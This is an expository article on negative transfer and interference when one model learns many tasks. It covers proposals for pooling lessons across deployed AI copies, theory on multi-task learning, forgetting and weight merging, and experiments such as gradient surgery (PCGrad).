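# Negative Transfer and Interference When One Model Learns from Many Different Tasks

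## The claim that copies can pool what they learn, and how pooling can fail

Negative transfer happens when learning other tasks makes a model worse at a task than if it had learned that task alone. It is one kind of interference, which is any harm that learning one task does to a model's performance on another. In the most drastic kind of interference, a model suddenly loses an old skill after training on a new one. Researchers saw this in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*.

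Part of the current interest in negative transfer and interference comes from the claim that copies of an AI model could pool what they learn on the job. A company can run thousands or millions of copies of one model, each doing different work. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit in a neural network influences the next. Identical copies have identical weights, so an adjustment computed on one copy can be applied to all the others, and each could gain from the experience of all. People cannot do this with their brains. But lessons from different kinds of work may damage one another when they are combined in a single set of weights.

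The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives a reason for copies to put what they learn into weights instead of leaving each other notes. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (2026), he imagines a queue of students who have never touched a saxophone. Each student reads the notes of those before her and then tries to play. He thinks no text they could write would let the last student play well on her first try, however long the queue.

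### Who expects pooling to work

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, based a general argument about digital minds on how easily they can share weights. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton (2023) compared digital computers with machines that, like brains, exploit the quirks of their own hardware. A brain-like machine can pass on its knowledge only by having a younger machine mimic its outputs, which is slow. Identical digital agents can study thousands of different datasets and average their weight changes, which Hinton gave as the reason chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person. A year later, in a question-and-answer session that Kalvapalle (2024) reported on, he said the advantage in sharing had persuaded him that digital intelligence is probably the better form, and that this was what worried him.

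The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt credits Hinton with the argument. His *What will GPT-2030 look like?* (2023) forecasts the properties of a hypothetical language model in the year 2030. Each copy of the model would learn from its conversations and send corrections to a central server, which would average them and update every copy. Steinhardt estimates in two ways that at least a million copies could learn in parallel at human speed. First, the computing power needed to train such a model would be enough for 1.8 million years of human-speed work, so if training took at most 1.2 years, the developer must own enough hardware to run 1.5 million copies. Second, a service with 250 million daily users would generate about a million person-days of text each day. A million days is roughly 2,700 years, which Steinhardt rounds to 2,500 years of learning per day.

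That total doesn't account for how much of the experience is new. A thousand copies doing the same consulting job would probably learn a lot, but the next thousand would learn less because they would mostly encounter the same situations. Varied work avoids this repetition, but its lessons are also more likely to conflict.

Patel has suggested that pooling the on-the-job experience of every deployed copy could cause an intelligence explosion without further progress in algorithms, a claim quoted in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*. Under a 2026 proposal, every user would have an agent whose weights change with its work, perhaps nightly. The developer would periodically average the agents' weights, give everyone the merged model, and let the agents diverge again. The plan depends on averaging preserving much of what each agent learned, which the experiments on merging test.

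### Who expects something less unified

Patel is more careful about the mechanics than his largest claim suggests. He separates updating one customer's weights from pooling all the customers' versions back into the main model, and he allows that pooling may be the harder technical problem, though he expects someone to solve it. He also gives an economic reason for making separate versions for companies rather than individual users. A set of weights runs efficiently only when it serves many requests at once, which he roughly calculates as more than 2,400 for a model like DeepSeek V3. A large firm can keep its own version that busy, but private weights for a single user might use computing power a hundred or more times less efficiently.

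Some observers instead expect a common base model to stay fixed while projects, teams or professions add removable layers of skill on top. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), an existing technique of this kind, trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the base unchanged. Transformer compares it to putting sticky notes in a cookbook, which works for small changes but can't turn the cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual. In an intermediate view, most of the knowledge is in a shared base that the developer synchronises every few weeks, and each team has a separate store. Secrecy also favours separation, because firms have little reason to let a competitor's agents inherit what their own agents learned. Even the 2026 proposal for repeated merging would keep the merging within one firm where business secrets are at stake.

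Another objection, a purely technical one, is that specialisation may be worth more than sharing. A model trained on both code and DNA sequences has a limited number of weights, and if code makes up nearly all its training data, many small facts about code may take precedence over one important fact about genomes. Defenders of pooling reply that nobody has shown this loss to be large, and that bigger general models have a good record against small specialised ones.

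Neither side was describing ordinary chatbots. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) reports that, as of January 2026, developers froze a model's weights before releasing it and made later updates in separate, controlled phases. A chatbot that remembers a user's name looks it up in stored text, without changing its weights.

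### How a model acquires a lesson

Developers train a model by reducing its loss, a number that measures how bad the model's outputs are on some task. The gradient of the loss lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Each training step subtracts a multiple of the gradient from the weights, so a model with weights w and gradient g moves to w − ηg, where η is a small step size.

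Language models are first trained at length to predict general text. Fine-tuning then trains them further on narrower material. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to imitate example answers they provide. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, a procedure scores them, and training strengthens whatever produced the high scores. Either method can leave a lesson, meaning a lasting change in behaviour that came from experience on some task. The shared model is the one set of weights meant to hold the lessons from all the tasks.

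Simple algebra shows why the pooling claim is plausible. Suppose many copies start from the same weights w, and copy i computes a gradient gᵢ from its own work. After one step with learning rate η, copy i has weights w − ηgᵢ. The average over all the copies is w − η times the average gradient, which is exactly the step a single model would take if it trained on all the copies' work at once. Large training runs rely on this when they spread data over thousands of processors and combine the results. Defenders of pooling conclude that updates from different copies obviously combine.

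They are right about single steps, where the identity holds however different the tasks are. It fails when copies take many steps before they are averaged, because each copy then computes its later gradients at weights that no other copy has. The identity therefore applies to averaging after every step, as in Steinhardt's forecast, but not to merging agents that have worked separately for a day or a month.

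Steinhardt supported his forecast with research on batch size, the number of examples behind one training step, which indicates that very large batches waste little up to some critical size. That research concerns noise, meaning how widely the gradients of individual examples scatter around their average, and so how many examples can usefully share a step. But even in the single-step case, a very precise average gradient can still point in a direction that helps one task at the expense of another.

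### Four routes into one model

The simplest way to teach one model many tasks is joint training, which uses a mixture of data from all the tasks at once. All the data must be in one place at the same time, and someone has to choose the proportions of the mixture.

In sequential training, a model learns tasks one after another, starting each stage from the previous stage's weights. This is closest to how a person learns, and it suits settings where new tasks keep arriving. Developers often add replay, which mixes data from earlier tasks into later stages.

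In weight merging, developers separately train copies of the same base model, each in one domain, and then combine these specialists by arithmetic on their weights. The simplest method is to average the weights. Another method uses task vectors. A task vector is the change that training made to a specialist's weights, calculated by subtracting the base model's weights from the specialist's. Developers can add several task vectors to the base model's weights. Merging is appealing in large part because it needs none of the original training data.

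Distillation also begins with specialists, but it trains a student model to reproduce their outputs without using their weights. This is the digital counterpart of the slow mimicry that Hinton ascribed to brain-like machines. Training usually reduces the KL divergence, a measure of how far the student's probabilities for each next word or word fragment are from the teacher's. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers and the teacher supplies the probabilities for them, so training corrects the mistakes the student actually makes.

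### How to measure the damage

To measure negative transfer, researchers compare the shared model's score on a task with the score of a model trained only on that task. Choosing a different single-task model as the baseline can reverse the conclusion.

In an invented example, a base model answers 40% of a set of legal questions correctly, a specialist with full training in law answers 70%, and a shared model that learned law along with nine other subjects answers 60%. The shared model scores 20 points higher than the base model but 10 points lower than the specialist, and that shortfall is negative transfer. But if the shared model split its computing budget evenly over the ten subjects, so that law received a tenth of what the specialist had, a fairer comparison is with a specialist stopped at the same point. If that specialist scores only 55%, the shared model is 5 points ahead at equal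 compute per task, and the other subjects appear to have helped.

All three comparisons are valid, but they answer different questions. Comparing the shared model with the base model shows whether it learned anything. Comparing it with an equal-compute specialist shows whether the other tasks helped or hindered, with the amount of practice held fixed. The fully trained specialist is the relevant test of the pooling claim, because the copies have already done their learning and the test should measure how much of it the shared weights retain. Ten specialists also have ten times as many weights in total, so a fair comparison that included total size would favour the shared model even where its scores are a little lower.

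The choice of measure also affects how large the loss looks. The shared model in this example keeps 86% of the specialist's score but only 67% of the specialist's improvement over the base model (20 of 30 points). An average over all ten subjects could rise even if law got worse.

Catastrophic forgetting is a sharp loss of an earlier skill after training on something new. Researchers measure it as the model's score on a task just after training on it, minus its score on the same task after later training. The difference can also be small because the model never learned the task.

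Two tasks' gradients conflict at a given training step when their inner product, the sum of their entry-by-entry products, is negative. If the gradients are g₁ and g₂, a small step of size η for the second task changes the first task's loss by about −η(g₁·g₂), so a negative inner product means that the first task's loss goes up. Researchers often report the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which runs from −1 for opposite directions to +1 for identical ones. The measure is precise and takes little compute, but it applies only to the current weights. Conflict can appear and vanish as the weights change, and it does not establish that the final model will be worse at anything.

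### One weight, two tasks

A model with a single weight w, whose output is w, is enough to show most of this. Task A has a target output of +1 and the loss (w − 1)², while Task B has a target of −1 and the loss (w + 1)². The base model starts at w = 0.

| Procedure | Final w | Loss on A | Loss on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Specialist in A | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Specialist in B | −1 | 4 | 0 |
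| Joint training | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A first, then B | −1 | 4 | 0 |
| Average of the two specialists | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Joint training stays at w = 0, where it began, because the gradients there are −2 and +2 and cancel. Sequential training fully learns B but leaves performance on A worse than before any training. Averaging the specialists gives the same compromise as joint training, but only because the two losses are equally steep. Distillation would do no better, because a student with one teacher that outputs +1 and another that outputs −1 can at best settle in the middle. The gradients conflict only between −1 and +1. If the model had started at w = 3, both gradients would at first have lowered the weight, and a researcher measuring conflict early in training would have found none.

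The model lacks information about which task it faces. Enlarging the model by merely adding a second weight v to the first, for an output of w + v, doesn't help, because the output is still one number and the tasks require two different ones.

The model can fit both tasks if it can tell them apart. Suppose it receives an input c that equals +1 on task A and −1 on task B, and its output is w + vc. The losses become (w + v − 1)² and (w − v + 1)². With w = 0 and v = 1, the model outputs +1 on A and −1 on B, and both losses are zero.

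The same distinction applies to ordinary work, such as when one client wants dates with the day first and another wants the month first. One model can learn both formats if the request shows which client is asking. Otherwise, no set of weights can satisfy both, so neither more training nor a larger model will help. Copies that pool their lessons would therefore have to preserve the circumstances in which each lesson was true.

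Even when one set of weights solves both tasks, averaging the specialists may not find it. If the two-weight model now starts at w = 0, v = 0, the two gradients are at right angles, so neither task disturbs the other. Joint training and training on A then B both find the perfect solution. The specialists end at (w, v) = (½, ½) and (−½, ½). Their average is (0, ½), which leaves a loss of 0.25 on each task. The solution needs v = 1, but each specialist moved v only halfway there, and averaging keeps it at ½. Adding both task vectors to the base instead gives (0, 1), which solves both tasks.

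If the label is fainter, with c equal to +0.5 on A and −0.5 on B, a perfect solution for both tasks still exists at w = 0 and v = 2, and joint training still reaches it. But the gradients conflict at the start, and the other three methods lose a good part of what the specialists learned. Training on A until its loss is zero and then on B until its loss is zero leaves a loss of 0.92 on A, only slightly better than the base model's 1. Averaging the specialists leaves a loss of 0.64 on each task, and adding their task vectors leaves 0.36.

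## Theoretical limits on pooling, sequencing and merging

The models with one or two weights are small enough to solve by hand. Theorists have proved more general results about joint training, sequential training and merging, some of which hold for any number of tasks. Each result depends on assumptions that don't fit large pretrained models, and some fit much worse than others.

### Pooling data from many tasks

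Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020) showed in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* that no algorithm can guarantee that a learner will do better with many related datasets than with one, even under conditions that look favourable. In their setting, there are N tasks with n examples each, and the learner wants a good classifier (a rule that gives each input one of two labels) for a target task, which for simplicity also has n examples. The tasks differ in which inputs come up and in how noisy the labels are, but the same classifier is best for all of them. So the tasks don't contradict one another, unlike the two clients with different date formats.

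A classifier's excess error is its error rate minus that of the best classifier. The learner's excess error shrinks with more data at a rate that depends on β, a number between 0 and 1 that describes the label noise. Formally, the probability that a classifier disagrees with the best one is at most C times its excess error raised to the power β, for some constant C.

When β is 1, a classifier's excess error is at least proportional to how often it disagrees with the best classifier. For example, if one label has a probability of 70% and the other 30% on every input, a classifier that disagrees with the best one on a tenth of inputs has an excess error of 4 percentage points. When β is 0, the condition imposes no restriction, because a probability can't exceed 1 anyway. Labels may then be so close to coin flips that a classifier can disagree with the best one on almost every input and still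 be hardly worse. Such data contain very little evidence about which classifier is best.

A learner with m examples from a single task can guarantee an excess error of order m^(−1/(2−β)) at best. Ignoring constants, the excess error for 100 examples is 1/100 = 0.01 when β is 1 and 1/√100 = 0.1 when β is 0. A thousand tasks with 100 examples each supply 100,000 examples. If each were as informative as an example from the target task, the excess error at β = 0 would fall to 1/√100,000, or about 0.003.

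An oracle, a procedure given advance information about how the tasks relate, can make such gains. Hanneke and Kpotufe describe each task's usefulness by a transfer exponent ρ, where n examples from the task are worth roughly n^(1/ρ) examples from the target. Ten thousand examples are thus worth roughly 10,000 target examples at ρ = 1 but only 100 at ρ = 2. The oracle pools the closest tasks and may leave out the others, even though all the tasks have the same best classifier.

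Without such information, no algorithm can guarantee better than order n^(−1/(2−β)) when β is below 1 and there are enough tasks. In the example with n = 100 and β = 0, the guarantee stays at about 0.1. A learner could get the same guarantee from the target's own examples, so the theorem rules out a guaranteed benefit from pooling but does not imply that pooling does harm.

The proof mixes a few good tasks with many poor ones. Only one input matters for choosing between two candidate classifiers. A good task always gives that input its correct label, so its dataset consists of n identical, correct examples. A poor task labels it almost at random, but occasionally also produces n identical examples by chance, and nearly half of these chance datasets have the wrong label. With enough poor tasks, they far outnumber the good datasets, and counting the datasets that favor each label no longer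 identifies the correct one.

Such luck becomes exponentially rarer as n grows, so the proof requires exponentially many tasks. At β = 0, the condition requires at least 2^(15n) poor tasks, up to a constant factor. For n = 100, that is more than 10^450. With a million tasks, the condition holds only if each task has at most about one example. A sharper proof might reduce the number, but as it stands, the theorem won't apply to any real collection of copies.

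The original proof also required n to be less than 2/β − 1. This is no restriction at β = 0, but at β = 0.5 it allows only one or two examples per task. In *When More Data Doesn't Help*, Hanneke and Xu (2026) removed this requirement with a new construction that works for any n, though it still requires exponentially many tasks. Their result contradicts Hanneke and Kpotufe's idea that larger datasets might let a learner compare and rank the tasks. Hanneke and Xu conclude that better algorithms will need extra information, such as which datasets are cleaner or which sources are closer to the target.

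Pooling can also substantially increase error, even with only two tasks. Another of Hanneke and Kpotufe's constructions combines a small target dataset with a large source dataset that has the same best classifier. At β = 0, their condition covers a target with 100 examples and a source with 80,000. The classifier that best fits the pooled data then has an expected excess error of at least 0.25 on the target, compared with an error on the order of 0.1 from using the target's examples alone. A rough intuition is that 80,000 near-coin-flips typically produce a chance imbalance of almost 300, which outweighs 100 reliable examples. The same pooled classifier performs well on the source task. The right mixture therefore depends on the task, which is a problem for anyone who wants a single model for all of them.

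One of the two main ways around these limits is low label noise. When β is 1, pooling all the data does nearly as well as the oracle can. Work with clear right answers, such as code that can be tested, is probably closer to this case than work that people judge by taste.

The other way around the limit is to know how the tasks rank by closeness to the target. The learner takes the closest task's data, then the closest two tasks' data, and so on. At each stage it keeps every classifier whose fit is within sampling noise of the best. Any classifier kept at every stage does about as well as the oracle, and the learner never needs to know β or the transfer exponents. Errors in the ranking do little harm unless they move a task between the group worth including and the group worth leaving out. Pooling without a ranking is also reasonable when a fixed share of all the examples comes from close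 tasks.

Low label noise does not always remove these limits. Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026), in *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning*, studied a learner that must return a good classifier for each of k data sources. With bounded label noise, a single task takes a number of examples proportional to 1/ε to reach excess error ε. They proved that learning k sources takes a number proportional to k/ε², unless the learner handles each source separately. At ε = 0.01, again ignoring constants, that is 10,000 examples per source instead of 100. Hanneke and Kpotufe's more favorable result for low noise requires every task to have the same best classifier.

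These theorems concern guarantees against the worst possible arrangement of tasks, for a learner that starts with no idea how the tasks relate and picks a classifier from a fixed set of limited complexity, so they are not forecasts for language models. A pretrained model starts with a great deal of relevant knowledge, and its developers know that tax law is closer to contract law than to poetry. They can also collect more examples of the target task, which improves the guarantee directly. Language models probably still need information about which lessons apply to which tasks, which adding more copies doesn't supply.

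### How much a shared representation can hold

Unlimited data would not help a shared model that lacked the capacity to fit all the tasks. Wu, Zhang and Ré (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning*, analysed a network in which k tasks share one layer and each task has its own output module. In the linear version, the shared layer turns an input into r numbers, and each output module takes a weighted sum of them.

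A single linear task needs only one such number. If r is at least k, the layer can store a separate solution for every task. The tasks then don't interfere with or help one another, so a task with little data overfits as it would alone. If r is smaller than k, the tasks have to share, and the result depends on how similar they are.

With two tasks and r = 1, both tasks must use the same one-dimensional projection of the input. This doesn't hurt either task if their ideal weight vectors lie along the same line, since each output module can rescale the projection or flip its sign. But similar weight vectors don't guarantee that one task will help another. In one simulation by Wu and colleagues, the source and target weight vectors had a cosine of about 0.96. A source whose inputs varied in the same directions as the target's improved performance on the target. A source with the same weight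 vector but inputs that varied in other directions made the target worse until it had a large number of examples.

They also trained an LSTM, an older type of network for text, on six text-classification tasks. The best single-task models had layer sizes that added up to 1,205, while the shared model did best with a layer of 100. Sharing raised average accuracy from 82.6% to 85.1% but lowered accuracy on classifying questions from 85.7% to 78.7%.

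Wu and colleagues conclude that developers should keep the shared layer small to force transfer. That advice is for small models with scarce data. They contrast their result with research on over-parametrised models, which have far more capacity than the models they studied. A large language model fine-tuned on a few thousand examples per task is also over-parametrised. Wu and colleagues' network also has a separate output module for each task, so the task is always specified, while a language model can lack that information.

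Khan (2026), in *Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning*, expresses the need for room in terms of information. Let Z be the shared representation, meaning the internal numbers that a network computes from an input, and suppose Z carries at most C bits of information about that input. Let Yₜ be the correct answer on task t. Khan's identity is:

sum over tasks of I(Z; Yₜ) = I(Z; all the answers together) + TC − Δ

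Here I(Z; Yₜ) is the number of bits that the representation Z provides about the answer to task t. TC, the total correlation, measures how much the answers overlap. It equals the bits needed to specify each answer separately, summed over the tasks, minus the bits needed to specify them all together. Δ is the overlap that remains among the answers once Z is known. Since Δ is never negative and Z can't provide more than C bits about the answers together, the sum on the left is at most C + TC.

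Suppose ten tasks each have a yes-or-no answer, with both answers equally likely. If the answers are independent, TC is zero, and a representation that carries 5 bits can provide only half a bit per task on average. At least one task must get half a bit or less, which limits its accuracy to about 89%. If instead all ten answers always match, specifying them takes 10 bits separately but only 1 bit together, so TC is 9 bits. A one-bit representation is enough for perfect accuracy on all ten tasks.

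Capacity must therefore grow roughly in proportion to the number of unrelated tasks. To provide at least b bits for each of T tasks, C must be at least Tb − TC. Otherwise at least one task gets fewer than b bits, however good the training procedure is.

Khan interprets Δ as interference, but Δ does not capture all of the harm. In the example with unrelated answers, the representation might record only the first five answers. Δ would then be zero, since no overlap remains to explain, but the model could do no better than guess on the other five tasks.

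Khan also used the identity to decide when to split tasks into groups with separate capacity. Splitting helps exactly when it reduces the leftover overlap by more than the useful overlap it cuts off between groups. To test this, Khan used LoRA to fine-tune BERT, a small language model from 2018, to recognise twelve emotions in text, treating each emotion as a task. With the same total adapter size of 8, one shared adapter scored an AUROC of 0.708 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), and adapters for groups of similar tasks scored 0.821. On eight language tasks that were more varied, the gain was much smaller, from 0.712 to 0.723 on an average of several metrics.

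A shortage of capacity can't fully explain the emotion results. Enlarging the shared adapter should have relieved the shortage or, at worst, made no difference. Instead, its score fell from 0.744 at size 4 to 0.596 at size 24, which looks more like a training problem.

The bound concerns what the representation of a single input, Z, must provide for all the tasks at once, so it doesn't imply that a language model must grow with every new task. If a request makes clear that the task is tax law, its representation doesn't have to carry anything about poetry. Khan derives a version of the bound for this case, in which the available capacity can vary with the task. The weights still have to store what the model learns from every task, but the bound on Z doesn't determine how much they can store.

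### What a later update does to an earlier lesson

A model's capacity limits how well even the best possible weights can perform across all its tasks. Training can produce much worse weights, because an update computed on one task does not reflect its effect on the others.

Suppose a model has weights w, and training on task B changes them by d. Let g be the gradient of task A's loss at w. Let H be the Hessian, the matrix that lists how fast each entry of the gradient changes as each weight changes. When the model has moved a fraction s of the way along d, the gradient on A is approximately g + sHd, so the loss on A is changing at a rate of (g + sHd)·d. Adding this up from s = 0 to s = 1 gives the total change:

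change in A's loss ≈ g·d + ½ d·H·d

Gradient conflict measures the first term. The second depends on curvature, meaning how steeply the loss on A rises as the weights move away from A's optimum in a given direction.

At A's optimum, g is zero, so a researcher who checks for gradient conflict there will find none, whatever task B is. But any update in a direction where A's loss is curved still raises that loss. The increase is half the curvature times the square of the step length, so a step of length 0.1 raises the loss by 0.005 if the curvature is 1 and by 0.5 if it is 100.

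Because of curvature, training on task B can raise task A's loss even when the two tasks' gradients have a positive inner product. Let g and H be the gradient and Hessian of A's loss, g_B the gradient of B's loss, and η the learning rate. The update is d = −ηg_B, and to second order it changes A's loss by −η(g·g_B) + ½η²(g_B·H·g_B). Suppose g·g_B is 1 and g_B·H·g_B is 100. A learning rate of 0.01 then lowers A's loss by 0.005, a rate of 0.02 leaves it unchanged, and a rate of 0.04 raises it by 0.04.

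Of these theoretical results, this one needs the least adjustment for large models. It applies to any smooth loss, but the approximation is good only for updates small enough that the curvature changes little. A real model is also rarely at an exact optimum for any task, so the first term seldom vanishes. How much curvature a trained language model has in the directions that new tasks push it can only be determined by measuring it during sequential training. If most of those directions are nearly flat, a model could learn a lot from new tasks before its performance on earlier ones fell much.

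### Learning tasks in turn

When a model learns many tasks in sequence, how much it forgets depends on their order. In *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022) worked out how much a linear model with more weights than examples can forget. They assumed that at least one set of weights solves every task perfectly, and that the learner trains on each task until its loss is zero before starting the next. They measured forgetting as the average loss on the tasks seen so far, scaled so that 1 is the worst possible value.

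In this setting, training on a task moves the weights to the nearest point that solves it, which never takes them further from the joint solution. Even so, Evron and colleagues proved that for some sequences of k tasks, forgetting comes within order 1/√k of its maximum, so a long enough sequence can erase nearly everything learned earlier.

A two-dimensional example shows how. Suppose each task's solutions form a straight line, and all the lines cross at one point, the joint solution. The model starts on the first task's line, one unit from the crossing point. The second task's line is tilted 1 degree from the first, the third task's line 2 degrees, and so on up to 90. Each stage of training moves the model to the nearest point on the next line, which reduces its distance from the crossing point by only about 0.015%. After ninety stages it is still 0.986 units away, in a direction at right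 angles to the first line. Its loss on the first task has risen from 0 to 0.97, even though each task differed only slightly from the one before. In the full construction, most of the tasks are bunched near the first one, so the loss rises in this way on nearly all of them.

When a model trains once on each of two tasks, it forgets the most if the angle between them is 45 degrees. At small angles the tasks are nearly identical, so a solution to one nearly solves the other. At right angles, training on one task doesn't disturb the solution to the other. If training keeps alternating between the two tasks, small angles eventually cause the most forgetting, because each round makes so little progress toward the joint solution.

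Repeating tasks in a fixed cycle rules out catastrophic forgetting. Evron and colleagues proved that when T tasks recur this way, forgetting after k stages is at most T²/√k, provided there have been more than T cycles. With ten tasks, this bound falls below 0.01 only after 100 million stages. Kong and colleagues later proved a bound of order T³/k, which reduces that number to around 100,000, ignoring constants. Evron and colleagues' lower bound shows that the worst case takes at least about 150 stages.

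A random task order does better. Evron, Levinstein and colleagues (2025), in *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back*, proved that expected forgetting falls at least as fast as 1/k^(1/4), regardless of the number of tasks or weights. They also proved that random order prevents catastrophic forgetting in a long enough sequence, even if no task repeats. Attia and colleagues have since improved the rate for the loss to 13/√k, a result that appears in *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?* (2025). The same paper shows that greedy rules, which choose each task based on the current weights, can cause catastrophic forgetting in a single pass where random order would not. Greedy rules regain a guarantee if tasks can repeat. According to *Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization* (2025), no continual-learning scheme can beat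 order 1/k in the worst case.

For a developer with a backlog of lessons from many copies, the practical implication is to shuffle the backlog and go through it more than once, which amounts to replay. This is harder when the work itself sets the order or when customers don't let the developer keep their data.

The assumptions make the problem easier by guaranteeing that a joint solution exists, which excludes contradictory tasks. They also make it harder, because the learner trains every task to zero loss and does nothing to protect earlier ones, whereas fine-tuning usually stops well before that. The results have some relevance to deep learning because very wide neural networks can behave almost like linear models during training. But a language model can change its internal features as it learns, so the angles between its tasks don't stay fixed, as the proofs require.

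### Adding and averaging specialists

The loss expansion also applies to merging. Suppose the specialist in task A has reached A's optimum. Adding τ_B, the task vector of a specialist in task B, moves the weights by d = τ_B. The gradient of A's loss is zero at A's optimum, so A's loss rises by ½ τ_B·H·τ_B, where H is the curvature of that loss. Merging is safe for A if B's specialist moved only in directions where A's loss is flat.

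This explains why adding task vectors solved both tasks in the two-weight model only when the label was clear. With the clear label, A's loss depended on the sum of the two weights, and B's task vector of (−½, ½) left that sum unchanged. With the fainter label, B's task vector changed the output on A by −0.6.

With more specialists, the cross terms between their task vectors matter too. Suppose each of nine other task vectors would raise A's loss by 0.005 on its own. If they point in unrelated directions, the cross terms cancel on average and the total increase is about 0.045. If all nine point the same way, their combined step is nine times as long as a single vector's and raises the loss 81 times as much, by 0.405.

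Averaging avoids most of this damage by shrinking every task vector, but that also removes much of what each specialist learned. The average of ten specialists contains only a tenth of A's task vector. If the other nine contribute nothing to A, the merged weights are still nine-tenths of the original distance from A's optimum, and under the quadratic approximation 81% of the improvement on A is lost. Choosing a scaling factor between plain averaging and plain addition only trades one kind of loss against the other, unless each task vector avoids the directions in which the other tasks' losses curve.

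In *Why Do More Experts Fail?*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tried to prove that the returns from merging must level off as developers add specialists. They treat LoRA's changes to the weights as random numbers with variance σ², and assume that any two specialists' changes have correlation ρ (not the transfer exponent above). The equal-weight average of n specialists then has variance σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n). With σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.2, the variance is 0.6 for two specialists, 0.4 for four and 0.28 for ten, and it never falls below 0.2.

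Wang and colleagues conclude that n can be at most σ²(1 − ρ)/Δ if each specialist must reduce the variance by at least a threshold Δ. In the example, this limit is 80 specialists for Δ = 0.01. Their own variance formula gives a limit of nine, because the ninth specialist reduces the variance by 0.011 and the tenth by only 0.009.

Lower variance may not be an improvement here, though. Averaging would help if several copies had trained on the same task, because their differences would be mostly noise. When the specialists have learned different tasks, much of the difference between them is what they learned. If ρ were zero, the average change would shrink toward zero as n grew, and the merged model would approach the base model. The formula is therefore a better description of how averaging dilutes what each specialist learned than of performance approaching a ceiling.

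Their other main argument uses Gaussian width, a measure of how far a set extends in a typical random direction. They estimate that the set of weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum has a width of √(2ε × the sum of 1/λᵢ), where λᵢ is the curvature in the direction that the i-th specialist adds. Because the square root grows more slowly as the sum increases, they conclude that each new specialist adds less than the one before.

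The conclusion that returns diminish holds if all the curvatures are equal. It can fail if later specialists add directions of lower curvature, as Wang and colleagues say they do. With curvatures of 1, 1/3 and 1/5, the running sums of the reciprocals are 1, 4 and 9. Their square roots are 1, 2 and 3, so the width grows by the same amount each time. The flattening of the square root alone therefore does not prove that returns diminish.

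Their experiments showed a plateau. They merged between two and ten LoRA specialists built on a model with 2 billion weights, using Model Swarms, a method that searches for good combinations. The score on a set of maths problems rose from 10.1% with two specialists to 16.2% with four, then fell to 15.0% with ten, but ten specialists did best at recognising emotions in dialogue. These benchmarks tested general skills, so they don't measure how much of what each specialist had learned was kept after the merge.

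Wang and colleagues caution that specialists trained by changing all the weights may behave differently from LoRA specialists, and that their theory assumes a single architecture. Identical copies of one model meet that assumption. The assumption of equal variances and equal correlations is harder to accept for varied work, since two copies that both practise tax law will probably change in ways more similar to each other than to a copy that writes poetry. A plateau at four or six specialists in these experiments is therefore weak evidence about where the limit lies for other models and training methods, and finding that limit requires measuring merging directly.

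## Experiments that train supervised tasks together

*Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?* (Standley, Zamir and colleagues, 2019) trained a separate network on every combination of five vision tasks to find out how the tasks affect one another, using about 4 million images from 3D scans of buildings. The tasks were labelling each pixel by the kind of object it shows (segmentation), estimating depth, estimating which way each surface faces (surface normals), finding keypoints and finding edges. Each of the 31 networks had a shared body and a small output module per task.

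As in the invented legal example, whether joint training helped depended on the baseline. A small network that learned all five tasks had a total loss 19% worse than five specialists of its own size, but 0.3% better than five specialists a fifth of its size. With enough compute for five full networks, the best arrangement used a different network for each task's predictions. Three of those networks had still trained on three tasks each, because the extra tasks improved the one prediction each network was used for.

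Tasks did not affect each other equally. Learning surface normals helped the other task in 15 of 16 two-task networks, but performance on surface normals tended to get worse.

The effects also changed with the size of the network. In a network with about 4 million weights, training on segmentation as well made edge detection 35% worse than training on edge detection alone in a half-size network. In a network with 16.5 million weights, the same pairing made edge detection 28% better. Across all the pairs, the effects in the two networks had a correlation of only 0.08. Whether two tasks interfere therefore depends on more than the tasks themselves. However, Standley and colleagues didn't search for the best training settings, so some of the difference may reflect how well the same settings suited each network.

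They suggested several causes of negative transfer without testing them: tasks may need to be learned at different rates, one task may dominate, or the tasks' gradients may interfere with each other. Interfering gradients became the standard explanation.

### Gradient surgery

In *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020) proposed that gradient conflict was a main obstacle to joint training. They expected harm when conflict coincided with a large difference in gradient size and with high curvature. The larger gradient then sets the direction of the step, and high curvature makes the step help the dominant task less than its gradient predicts and hurt the other task more. They did not think conflict was harmful by itself, since a small step along the average gradient still lowers the average loss.

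Their remedy, PCGrad (short for "projecting conflicting gradients"), changes each training step as follows:

1. Compute a separate gradient for each task.
2. Compare each task's gradient with those of the other tasks, taken in random order.
3. Where the inner product is negative, remove the part of the gradient that points against the other task's. For g₁ and g₂, this means replacing g₁ with g₁ − (g₁·g₂ / |g₂|²)g₂. Otherwise leave the gradient alone.
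4. Add up the resulting gradients and take an ordinary step.

Suppose g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−0.5, 1). Their inner product is −0.5, so they conflict. PCGrad replaces g₁ with (0.8, 0.4), which is perpendicular to g₂, and replaces g₂ with (0, 1), which is perpendicular to g₁. It then uses the sum of the new vectors, (0.8, 1.4), whereas ordinary joint training would use the sum of the original ones, (0.5, 1).

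In this example, ordinary joint training already helps both tasks. With a small learning rate η, it lowers the two losses by about 0.5η and 0.75η. PCGrad lowers them by 0.8η and 1.0η, mostly because its step is 44% longer. With steps of equal length, PCGrad would lower them by about 0.55η and 0.69η, which is slightly better than joint training for the first task and slightly worse for the second.

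PCGrad matters more when the gradients differ in size. If g₂ is ten times as long, at (−5, 10), the ordinary sum is (−4, 10), and a descent step using it raises the first task's loss by 4η. PCGrad's sum is (0.8, 10.4), and a step using that lowers the loss by 0.8η.

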